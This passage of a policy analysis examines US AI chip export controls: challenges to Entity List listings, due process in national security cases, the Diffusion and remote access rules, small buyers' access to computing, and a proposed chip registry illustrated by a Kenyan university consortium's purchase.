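Some requests succeed, and the committee reviews the whole list every year. But the 30-day deadline doesn't guarantee a quick result. According to Just Style, the textile group Esquel complained that after months of talks about one of its subsidiaries, the US government could not give "any concrete timeline" for removal. A law review comment by Moloney (2025) supports BIS's authority to make these decisions but also criticises listings for delays and a lack of transparency.

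### Why Esquel lost in court

The subsidiary was Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the United States accuses China of using Uyghurs and other minorities for forced labour. The committee listed it in July 2020 for using such labour. The company denied this and sued in 2021. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the listing.

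The main obstacle was that the Export Control Reform Act bars challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act. Such a challenge would have let the court review whether Commerce had enough evidence and had explained its decision properly. The company could still argue that Commerce had acted "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers, but to win it had to show that Commerce had plainly broken a clear and mandatory limit set by Congress. The judges compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

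Esquel argued that the Act allowed listings for reasons such as weapons and terrorism, but not for human rights abuses. The court found no clear prohibition on listing a company for such abuses. Esquel also argued that Commerce had not given the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires. The court doubted that it could hear this kind of complaint, and said that it would not examine the facts or the explanation in any case.

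This would leave little hope for the cancer institute whose chips the registry had recorded under a blacklisted company's name, because its complaint would be that officials had the facts wrong. The institute might get the registry entry corrected, but a judge could not make the committee reconsider a listing merely because the evidence was weak. The federal appeals court for the western states has taken a similar view, holding that Commerce's export control decisions were in effect beyond judicial review, according to Hall Approved's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, which reproduces a summary of the ruling.

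Congress could have chosen otherwise. The United States also blacklists companies and bars their goods from import because of forced labour, and courts can review those listings more fully. In *Camel Group Co., Ltd. v. United States of America* (2026), a judge of the US Court of International Trade sent one such decision back to the officials who made it.

### Companies that nobody has named

BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend the Entity List's restrictions to unlisted foreign companies that are at least half owned by a listed company. In November 2025, BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. It has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule will take effect after that date unless BIS extends the suspension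 again.

The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains how to count ownership. Stakes held by different listed companies add up, so stakes of 30% and 20% together trigger the rule. The restrictions also pass down a chain of companies. If a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the rule covers B, although the listed company's indirect stake is only 25%. Control alone does not count, so a listed company that appointed most of a board but owned 49% of the shares would not trigger the rule.

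The rule would close a loophole, because a listed company can now set up an unlisted subsidiary and keep buying. But BIS would not have to name the affiliates or notify them. An affiliate might first learn that it was being treated as listed when a supplier cancelled an order, possibly because of an outdated ownership record. An affiliate could ask the committee for an exemption, but the committee would decide by the same unanimous vote.

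BIS extended the suspension without first asking for comments, which export control law allows. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) adds that BIS has put off considering the comments it already received on the rule itself.

A chip registry that recorded owners would make a rule like this much easier to apply. It could also spread mistakes, since one wrong entry for a parent company would affect every subsidiary. The registry's operator should at least tell each affected company which ownership record was used.

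### The UN Ombudsperson

The United Nations Security Council keeps a sanctions list of people and groups linked to Al-Qaida and Islamic State. Every member state must freeze their assets. Originally, a person could get off the list only if all 15 members of the Council's sanctions committee agreed, and had no independent body to turn to. The Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal, and strengthened the office in 2011. A petition proceeds roughly as follows:

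1. The petitioner writes to the Ombudsperson, who forwards the petition to the committee and the states concerned.
2. The Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information from those states, and can take two more if necessary.
3. Over the next two months, which the Ombudsperson can also extend by two, the Ombudsperson puts the case to the petitioner, usually in person, and then writes a report with a recommendation.
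4. The committee considers the report. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the person on the list, the listing stays.
5. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the person comes off the list 60 days after the committee finishes its review, unless all 15 members vote to keep the listing or one of them refers the case to the Security Council.

The last step reverses the original rule, under which the committee had to be unanimous to remove someone. It now has to be unanimous to overrule a recommendation for removal. Removal from the Entity List still requires a unanimous vote. A chip registry could adopt the newer rule by appointing an independent reviewer whose recommendation to remove a company would take effect unless the custodians unanimously rejected it, so that no government could keep a rival's company on the blacklist by itself.

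About two-thirds of the roughly 90 petitions decided through the Ombudsperson process by the early 2020s ended in removal. This share doesn't measure how many of the original listings were wrong, because people with a strong case are more likely to apply and the Ombudsperson considers whether the listing is justified today. Someone who did support Al-Qaida and later broke with it can therefore succeed. Still, if the committee alone had heard these requests, many of these people would probably have stayed on the list longer.

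States do not have to show the Ombudsperson their secret evidence, and the office covers only this one UN list. The procedure also takes six to ten months before the committee begins its review, which would be far too slow for a company waiting for chips.

### The Kadi judgments

European judges pressed the Security Council to improve its procedure. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the UN list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets because the UN required it. He said he had done nothing wrong and had never seen the evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favour, holding that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision, and that the EU had violated his rights to defend himself and to have a court review his case.

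The court accepted that the EU could not warn people before the first freeze, because they would move their money, but ruled that the EU had to give them reasons at the time or soon afterwards. It left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, invited his comments and kept him on the list.

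Kadi sued again, and in 2013 the Court of Justice upheld a lower court's decision to annul the new listing. The Court set a standard that a chip registry could use. The authority has to show that at least one of its reasons is specific enough and has a solid basis in fact, and the person does not have to prove innocence. If some evidence must stay secret, the judges can read it themselves and decide how much the person may see. If the authority will not show it even to the judges, they decide without it. In Kadi's case, one reason was too vague and the EU had offered no evidence to support the others.

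By then the UN had removed him from its list, in October 2012, after he applied to the Ombudsperson. He had been on the list for eleven years, about twice as long as a durable AI chip lasts.

Under the Kadi standard, a European court would ask whether Changji Esquel had used forced labour, a question the D.C. Circuit declined to examine. Kadi had a stronger claim because his assets were in the EU, whereas Esquel was asking for access to American exports, which nobody has a right to receive. Even so, the European standard is better for an owner who was listed because of a factual mistake.

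### Secret evidence in American courts

An American company can have better protection under the Constitution than under export control law. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking anyone's liberty or property without "due process of law", and this protection covers corporations. Esquel also made a due process claim, but the 2022 ruling did not decide it.

Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, won a due process claim in a national security case. It had bought several wind farm companies in Oregon, near a US Navy site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014) that it could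 still consider whether the procedure was fair. It found that Ralls had lost property without due process. According to Justia's summary, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), Ralls should have had access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond.

A company with property in the United States could therefore probably bring a constitutional claim against an export listing, despite the bar in the Export Control Reform Act. If it won, it would get a fairer procedure, but the government could still reach the same decision.

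Two rulings from August 2026 show how unpredictable this protection is. Both concerned the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", which bars them from some federal contracts. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, see and answer the unclassified evidence before listing the company. The judges reasoned that the listing both damaged Hesai's reputation and took away its right to compete for contracts. The Pentagon argued that its failure to do so was harmless because Hesai had not shown what it would have submitted. The court replied that nobody could know what difference a hearing would have made.

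Four days earlier, the same court had rejected a similar claim by the drone maker DJI in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). DJI argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe because it still dominated the world market. It had not properly raised the argument about contracts that Hesai won with. A cloud company that could no longer buy AI chips might have more success than DJI in arguing that it had been shut out, since it can hardly do business without those chips.

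DJI did win on another point. The Pentagon had blacked out all of one section of its reasons except the heading. The lower court had filled the gap with evidence from other parts of the report, but the appeals judges held that a court may not invent reasons on an agency's behalf. They sent the case back for the lower court to read the secret version and consider whether DJI or its lawyers should have some access to it.

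Courts often don't grant that access. Kamaluddin Nabizada, whom the US Treasury sanctioned in May 2022, argued that the Treasury had violated his rights by withholding classified information, but he lost, according to Global Sanctions' *US District Court rejects Afghan sanctions delisting application* (2026). The Treasury had taken until 2024 to reject his October 2022 request for removal. It has since launched an online portal that should make requests easier to file but doesn't give applicants the evidence against them.

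### A frozen shipment under the Mathews test

American courts often decide how much procedure someone deserves with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case from 1976. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a hearing beforehand. The court weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the current procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
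- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Eldridge lost because the court thought that written medical evidence was fairly reliable, that he could have a full hearing later, and that he would receive back payments if he won it.

Suppose BIS freezes 1,000 H100s at a port because a registry has flagged the buyer. At their launch price, the chips are worth about $34 million. If they are useful for four years and lose value evenly, the buyer loses about $700,000 a month, or half the chips' value over a two-year wait. Eldridge could receive back payments, but the buyer can recover this loss only if the registry pays compensation.

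If BIS relied on the flag alone, it would be wrong 84% of the time in the example above. BIS could cheaply reduce these errors by telling the buyer which record caused the flag and asking for an explanation. This would probably clear up many typing errors and network faults within days.

The government has a strong interest in stopping the shipment without warning, but once customs has the crates, it can explain itself at little risk because the chips can't go to China. Cost is a more serious objection. If a monthly check produced 5,945 flags and each took two hours to review, BIS would need about 80 full-time reviewers, far more than the ten new employees in the official cost estimate for the Chip Security Act. Reviewing flags by owner instead of by chip would greatly reduce the work, because so many false alarms share a cause.

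On balance, the test favours an immediate freeze followed by a prompt hearing. An automatic refusal of all future licences would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

### Buyers without American ties

Many who need this protection may not have it. The D.C. Circuit held in 1999 that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights there. Hesai had an American subsidiary, and Ralls was an American company with property in Oregon, so a Malaysian university with no American subsidiary or property could not rely on their victories.

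The university might argue that it already owned chips it had paid for that were still in an American warehouse, though that would depend partly on the sales contract. Its supplier has constitutional rights and could sue, but may not want to, because it needs BIS's approval for every large sale. The regulation excludes American buyers from the Entity List, so the list mainly affects foreign buyers, who have the weakest claim to a hearing.

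A registry could correct this in its charter by giving every registrant the same rights, wherever it is based. Member countries would have to promise to honour those rights in their own law, or foreign registrants could not enforce them.

### The case for acting fast and in secret

Smugglers can move chips and replace shell companies quickly. If BIS had to send its evidence to a suspect and wait a month for a reply, the chips would often be gone by then. Disclosure could also endanger an employee by helping the company identify them as the source, or reveal which tricks a location check can detect.

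American law lets the government act first and give a hearing later if it shows a particular need to, as the judges in the Hesai case agreed. They cited a case in which officials seized a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away. Crates of chips can also be moved before a hearing. The Pentagon had argued that Hesai, if warned, might hide its ownership or move assets to new companies. The judges weren't convinced, because Hesai was a publicly traded company that the Pentagon had already listed once, but they might well accept the same argument about a new shell company.

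Once officials have frozen the chips or listed the company, the need for speed no longer justifies a delay in giving reasons. The need for secrecy can justify a longer delay, since an informant could be in danger for years.

### Possible compromises

A **temporary measure** that expires automatically would protect both sides. BIS could hold a shipment for, say, ten days without notice, then have to release it unless an independent reviewer agreed to an extension. In the frozen-shipment example, ten days would cost the buyer about $230,000. That is a lot for a small company, so the registry should compensate the buyer if the flag was wrong.

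The owner also needs **reasons it can answer**. An unclassified summary could omit the source and still state the allegation, such as that 400 of the chips the owner declared in Johor left the building in March. The owner could then offer an inspection. If the summary cited only "activities contrary to national security", the owner would have nothing specific to disprove, and the summary would probably be too vague to meet the Kadi standard.

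If even a useful summary would reveal too much, a **cleared advocate** could help. British courts use security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, who read the secret evidence and challenge it on the affected person's behalf. After reading the evidence, they generally may not discuss the case with that person, so they may never learn of an innocent explanation. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that a person under a control order, which restricts a terrorism suspect's movements, must receive enough information to instruct the advocate effectively. An advocate is therefore a poor substitute for a summary, although the two work well together. Rival governments would also have to agree on whose clearance to trust.

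**Deadlines** would help chip owners most, because chips lose value quickly. BIS can already confirm a decision to an exporter in writing within two working days, so it could reasonably send the buyer a short notice in the same time. The rules should also specify what happens if officials miss a deadline. Officials have little reason to hurry if the freeze continues, but if it lapses they will occasionally have to release a smuggler's chips. When the only evidence is a single flag, releasing the chips seems better, because five out of six such owners in the example would be innocent.

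## Chip export rules and buyers who need access

Export rules control access to AI chips partly by setting what each buyer must prove. A trusted buyer may only have to be listed in its supplier's monthly report, while a less trusted one must apply for a licence and wait. This difference most affects those seeking access to computing power, such as universities and small firms that own little of it. Since January 2025, the United States has tried or considered three approaches that each treat these buyers differently.

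### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide for foreign buyers, compares it to wartime rationing. The rule sorted countries into three groups. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the top group included 18 close US partners. Countries in this group could get chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could get none. More than 100 countries fell in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, and the rule capped how much computing power each could import.

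The caps used a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Buyers in the middle group had three main routes:

| Route | Limit | Roughly how many H100s | What the buyer had to show |
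|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year | 1,700 | That its orders for the year stayed under the limit |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP for the whole country until the end of 2027 | 50,000 | Whatever the licence application required |
| Approved data-centre operator | About 5 billion TPP per company by the end of 2027 | 320,000 | Its security, its compliance programme and its dealings with embargoed countries |

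Small orders did not count towards a country's cap. The White House said that most chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities and medical institutions. A university buying 64 H100s would therefore have had little trouble. The rule was harder on medium-sized companies, which had to race other importers for their country's quota or seek approval as a data-centre operator. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculate that this approval would have given a single company an allowance more than six times its country's cap.

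The caps also did not depend on population. Iceland, with about 390,000 people, could have imported one H100 for every eight residents, while India could have imported one for every 29,000.

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, buyers in the top group also had to certify, for some purchases, that they would not move the chips to a country outside the group or rent them to customers there. Above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

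BIS announced in May 2025, days before most of the requirements were due to begin, that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and many of the countries in the middle group had objected to it. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, and a European Commission spokesperson said the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had sent a message to 120 nations that they could not count on the United States for AI.

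### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration was working on a replacement whose conditions depended on the size of the order. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips* summarises the report. The draft was unfinished and the summary is second-hand, so the details are uncertain:

- Buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips might still need a licence, unless the manufacturer monitored how they used the chips and prevented them from linking the chips into a cluster.
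- For more than 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances, as Saudi Arabia already does.
- For 200,000 or more, the buyer would have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees, and let export control officers visit its sites.

The largest buyers would mostly have had to spend money and accept inspections, while the smallest would have had to give up privacy. The small-order exemption would also have done little for a university that wanted to train models, because training anything large would require linking its 64 chips. A hospital that only wanted to run a finished model on a single server might have accepted the terms.

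### The remote access rule

The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and replaces its worldwide caps with controls on particular countries and uses.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removes the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption and its programme for approving data centres.

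An American cloud company could therefore install 5,000 H100s in Johor without a licence, but a nearby Malaysian university would apparently need one for 64. BIS decides applications case by case. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS considers how effective the destination's export controls are and how well the country works with it, so the university's chances depend partly on its government.

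The monthly reports amount to a small registry. Greenberg Traurig list their contents:

- every party to the sale, its role, and the headquarters of its parent companies
- the destination, and any end user other than the company receiving the chips
- the product, its export classification, its TPP and the quantity
- the date of each shipment or transfer

The reports don't include serial numbers or building addresses, so they could show that a company bought 5,000 chips but not whether a particular seized chip was one of them. The exporter does the paperwork, and the buyer mainly has to say who owns it and who will use the chips. This would suit a university well, but only American-owned buyers qualify for the exemption.

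### Renting chips under the new rule

Until November, Chinese companies could generally rent AI chips in other countries legally. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that it knows gives, or will give, companies based in Macau or an embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. Sites that share work over a network count together. The limit does not apply to computing used only to recommend products or content, for example by online shops, if the data centre reports it.

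The threshold is low for a rule aimed at advanced models. At 30% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about 17 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. But a much higher threshold would have been easy to evade, because a customer could rent from several unconnected data centres.

The embargoed countries include some of the world's poorest. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Haiti among them. A university in Kinshasa could rent 64 chips without reaching the threshold by itself. But the rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, which leaves some doubt about whether each customer has its own allowance. If customers share one, and a data centre already rents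 740 H100s to Chinese companies, the university's 64 would take it over the limit, and the operator would probably turn the university away.

Customers also have to disclose more. The exporter must find out whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control any of the data centre's customers. According to Holland & Knight, if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know that the use is prohibited. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters should keep records of the data centre's customer checks. Details about a cancer institute that rents chips could therefore reach the cloud company's hardware supplier, and BIS if it audits the supplier.

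These checks can extend beyond the direct customer. If a Brazilian start-up rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the chips it rents count. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may have to ask about their customers' customers, which their existing contracts may not allow.

The restriction continues after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence if it later starts providing this much computing power to restricted companies, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

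BIS's authority for this is open to doubt. It had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. A data centre that sued would face the same limits on judicial review as Changji Esquel, but would seem to have a stronger argument that BIS had exceeded its powers.

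Congress may settle the matter with the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and includes provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. Eastland reports that the act is in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, which Congress had not passed by early December 2026. An earlier bill by Jim Banks, the senator behind the AI Overwatch Act, would have let American companies buy AI chips before the chips went to China. Nvidia lobbied against that bill, and Congress dropped it in 2025.

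### Who lacks computing power

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, studied where people can rent AI chips. They searched the websites of nine large American, Chinese and European cloud companies for the locations of their AI data centres at the end of 2024. These data centres were in just over 30 countries, about a sixth of the world's countries. The count leaves out smaller cloud companies and private clusters, so some of the other countries will have chips, but probably not many.

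Access is also uneven within rich countries. In 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at 3 or less out of 5. The sample is small, and dissatisfied researchers may have been more likely to reply. The team also found that researchers with only four GPUs could reproduce a billion-parameter language model in 18 days. Its developers had trained it in three days on 64 GPUs.

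This evidence shows a gap, but it does not show that export rules caused it. At the launch price, 64 H100s cost about $2.2 million, which most universities could not afford whatever the export rules were. Paperwork and delay matter most to universities that have the money, which often comes from a grant with a deadline.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS might approve more licences if Malaysia kept better records, but local buyers would have to report to two governments.

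### The case for renting instead of owning

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and promote cloud access instead. Barnett wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development if they decide to, which would require finding and monitoring the chips.

Tracking AI chips is fairly easy today because most AI computing power is in a few large data centres. Barnett worries that it will get harder even if the large data centres keep their share, because the risk depends on the absolute number of chips that nobody can find. Untracked chips that made up only 2% of the total would still be a problem if they were enough for one large training run. Widespread ownership would also be very hard to reverse, since a government would have to recover chips from thousands of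 owners. Cloud access avoids this by letting small users do their work without owning chips.

Small clusters could also become dangerous if the files of a catastrophically dangerous model leaked. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, so anyone with a small cluster could use the leaked model.

The argument is persuasive for unrecorded chips, but much less so for small owners who register. Suppose 1,000 universities each owned 64 H100s. Together they would have 64,000, about 0.3% of the 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 and a tenth of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled computing power. If the registry listed them all, officials would know where to go in an emergency. Using them for one secret training run would require the help of hundreds of universities.

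Small commercial buyers are a bigger risk, since some are smugglers' shell companies. A ban on direct sales to small buyers would stop those companies from placing small orders, but they could pose as large buyers, as the front company in the Supermicro case allegedly did. Barnett's advice also assumes that governments may one day want to stop AI development. A government that thinks this unlikely would be accepting the policy's drawbacks for little benefit.

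### What renters give up

Renting is often cheaper than buying. If an H100 costs $34,000 to buy and $2 an hour to rent, 17,000 hours of rental cost as much as the chip. Over four years, renting is cheaper for anyone who uses the chip less than about 49% of the time. These assumed prices leave out the owner's costs for electricity, staff and the rest of the server, and including them would favour renting further. A laboratory that keeps its chips busy day and night would probably still do better to buy.

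The renter depends on the provider, though. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. A university whose software and data are on one company's servers will find it expensive to leave, and providers can raise prices or give scarce chips to larger customers. If nobody in a country may own chips, its engineers also get less experience running them.

Control over data is a harder problem for some users. The law may require a hospital to keep patient records in its own country. If no cloud company offers AI chips there, the hospital can't rent chips to process those records. Even if a provider has a local data centre, it could learn how much computing the hospital uses and when, and a foreign court might order it to hand over data. Encryption reduces this risk, but the hospital would still have to trust the provider's equipment.

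The November rule also shows how quickly a renter can be cut off. It gave some data centres 90 days to obtain licences, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to prepare for interruptions to their services. The firm adds that the president has talked about restricting data centres that American companies run abroad, though his plans are unclear. An owner can usually keep using its chips after the rules change, unless the chips need regular permission to run.

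Providers may also drop customers who have done nothing wrong. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because checking these customers cost more than the accounts earned. A cloud company could easily make the same calculation about a university in an embargoed country that rents eight chips.

A fairer policy would let small buyers choose between cloud access and owning chips that they register. Governments that steer small buyers to the cloud should require providers to give long notice before ending service, time to retrieve data, and an independent appeal. These protections would help if a provider itself chose to end service, but they could not keep the service running if the provider's government prohibited it.

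### Lighter duties for small buyers

**Exemption by size** is the simplest remedy. The Diffusion Rule's limit of about 1,700 H100s a year would have covered almost any university, but smugglers could have used it too. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling comes to about 330,000 H100-equivalents a year, which about 200 shell companies could have bought under the exemption. With a limit of 64 a year, smugglers would need more than 5,000 shell companies, which would be much harder to hide. The lower limit would not help a small cloud company that needed 500 chips. Whatever the limit, buyers exempt from the licence should still have a registry entry, so that officials could notice 20 new companies at one address.

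**Simple forms** would reduce the paperwork for each application, which depends little on the number of chips. If an application takes 40 hours of staff time, a university buying 64 chips spends about 38 minutes per chip, while a company buying 5,000 spends about 29 seconds. The seller could fill in the model, serial numbers and date, leaving the buyer to confirm its name, owner and site. A short form is also easy for a smuggler to complete, so officials would have to check more of the answers, for example by calling the university.

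**Fees scaled to means** would help small owners only a little, because their main expense would be staff time. At $1 per chip, a university with 64 chips would save only $64 a year. The custodian could waive the fee for any recognised university or public hospital without asking about its income, and the registry would lose almost no revenue.

**Shared registration** addresses that expense. Many countries have a research network that connects universities to the internet. Such a network could employ one export specialist, register its members' chips and answer officials' questions. But officials might treat the members as one owner. Fifty universities with 64 chips each would have 3,200 together, which is above several proposed thresholds for registration or monitoring. One member's mistake could also delay everybody's orders. The rules would therefore have to keep each university's entry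 separate and make each university responsible only for its own chips. Small firms would need a similar service, perhaps from a trade association, although members might not want to show their plans to a competitor's staff.

### Deadlines and faster licences

Automatically approving applications that are still undecided after a deadline would protect buyers from a slow agency. US export rules set a general limit of 90 days for resolving licence applications, but officials can pause the count, and an application is not automatically approved when the limit passes.

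Automatically approving applications that officials haven't checked by a deadline would let some smugglers through. Suppose officials receive 1,000 applications for small orders and have checked only 800 by the deadline. If 1% of applicants are smugglers, about two of the 200 unchecked orders would go to smugglers. With a limit of 64 chips per order, they would get at most 128 chips, while 198 honest buyers would avoid a longer wait. With a limit of 1,700, the smugglers could get 3,400. Automatic approval therefore makes sense only for small orders.

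Smugglers would also learn to submit hundreds of applications at once to overwhelm the reviewers. The agency could respond by limiting automatic approval to buyers that had existed for several years or that a known university or hospital had vouched for. New firms would then wait longer, which is probably unavoidable. Officials might also refuse doubtful applications just before the deadline to be safe, so a refusal should come with reasons that the buyer can answer.

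Faster licences could also reward buyers for registering. The Diffusion Rule did something similar on a large scale by letting data-centre operators that accepted its security and reporting conditions import far more than others. Small buyers could not realistically meet those conditions, so a registry could require much less of them, such as a correct entry and an annual confirmation that the chips were still in place, and in return guarantee a decision on their next order within ten working days.

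This would also give owners a reason to keep their entries up to date, which the LEI system often fails to do. But a smuggler could build a clean record by registering 64 chips and keeping them in place for a year, then use the faster licence to order 1,000 for diversion. The faster licence should therefore cover only orders about as large as those the buyer has already accounted for.

A promise of faster approval for registered buyers would have to be binding, or registration would be another burden for small buyers. Neither the June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act nor Nvidia's tracking requirement guarantees faster approval.

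## A combined design, followed through one purchase

The following design is the author's own construction. Nobody has built it, and some of its parts exist only as prototypes or on paper. It has six main parts:

- National custodians hold the full entries for chips in their countries.
- An encrypted directory, like the one in the gun registry design, matches each serial number to a custodian. Five organisations hold shares of its key, and any three of them can run a search.
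- Each custodian publishes a monthly cryptographic commitment to its whole list.
- Authorities in other countries can ask whether a chip is where its licence says, and get "yes", "no" or "unknown".
- A log keeps a sealed copy of every question.
- An independent reviewer with powers like those of the UN Ombudsperson hears disputes.

The directory, the commitments and the log form a shared layer, and several members run copies of it.

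Suppose twelve Kenyan universities form a consortium and buy 2,048 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which support attestation. Even at the H100's launch price, the order would cost about $70 million. Suppose also that the seller needs an export licence, which names a hall in Nairobi. The hall draws more than 2 megawatts, so the consortium counts as a large owner and has to file updates and admit inspectors.

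### From the factory to Nairobi

The maker gives each chip a serial number and a secret signing key, and sends the list of serial numbers to the American custodian. The seller later fills in most of the sale record, and the consortium confirms its own name and the site. The directory shows the American custodian as responsible until the Kenyan one accepts the chips.

Chips could disappear between those two events. Baker sketched a hypothetical treaty that would allow advanced AI chips only in factories, data centres, storage or disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. The registry could adopt a similar time limit, so that both custodians get an alert if the chips have not reached Nairobi within, say, 60 days.

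When the chips arrive, a Kenyan inspector counts them. The custodian then hashes each entry with its own salt and adds it to the national list. At the end of the month, only the root goes to the shared layer. The list always has 131,072 places, most of them empty, so its size does not reveal how many chips Kenya has.

### A question from Washington

Three months later, BIS asks whether one of the chips is at the location on its licence. The keyholders' joint calculation leads BIS to the Kenyan custodian, and a second joint calculation gives BIS a yes or no. Nobody has yet built or tested this yes-or-no version.

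"Yes" means that an inspector has seen the chip at the licensed site and that the chip passed its latest monthly location check. To pass, the chip must send a signed reply to a server in Nairobi within 30 milliseconds. A reply that fast shows that the chip is within 3,000 km of the server, which rules out China but doesn't prove that the chip is still in the hall. "Unknown" covers chips that are in transit, switched off or awaiting a new check. The custodian may answer "no" only if a person has confirmed that the chip is somewhere else.

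BIS already knows the owner and site from the licence application, so the short answer is useful mainly because other members can ask the same question without learning who the owner is or where the site is.

### The check that fails

One morning a cable breaks, and the hall's internet provider sends its traffic through London. The signal for each check now travels the distance between Nairobi and London four times, which takes at least 136 milliseconds. The fastest replies take 180 milliseconds, so the chips could be up to 18,000 km away, which is almost anywhere on Earth, and all 2,048 fail the location check at once.

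The custodian changes the chips' status to "unknown" and opens one case for the whole group. Within two working days it tells the consortium which check failed, how slow the replies were and what evidence would resolve the case. The consortium has ten working days to answer. Its chips keep running because nothing in the design can switch them off.

Meanwhile, BIS makes its monthly checks, gets "unknown" for 20 of the chips, and freezes the consortium's next order of 256. The freeze lasts ten days unless the reviewer extends it.

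The consortium sends the provider's fault report and invites an inspector, who picks 60 chips at random and finds them all. If 5% of the chips had been missing, a sample of 60 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. BIS says it has a tip that the chips have moved, but its summary gives no date or destination. The reviewer, who is neither Kenyan nor American, reads the tip in full and finds that the inspection contradicts it. The freeze ends, and the registry repays the consortium the roughly $60,000 in value it lost.

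In this ending, BIS would have to obey the reviewer only if Congress made such rulings binding, which it has not done.

The custodian then restores the "yes" and notes the cause of the failure. It can't alter last month's commitment, so it records the correction in the next one. The reviewer opens the sealed log entries to find out who received "unknown", sends them the new answer and requires them to correct their own files. Every answer expires after 30 days, so an authority can't act on an old one.

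| Step | Who learns what |
|---|---|
| Manufacture | The maker and the American custodian learn the serial numbers and the model |
| Sale | The seller, BIS and the Kenyan custodian learn the owner and the site. The directory's operators can see roughly how many entries changed |
| Commitment | Every member sees one new code for Kenya, which reveals no entry and no total |
| First question | BIS learns "yes". The Kenyan custodian learns that BIS asked about one of its chips, but not which |
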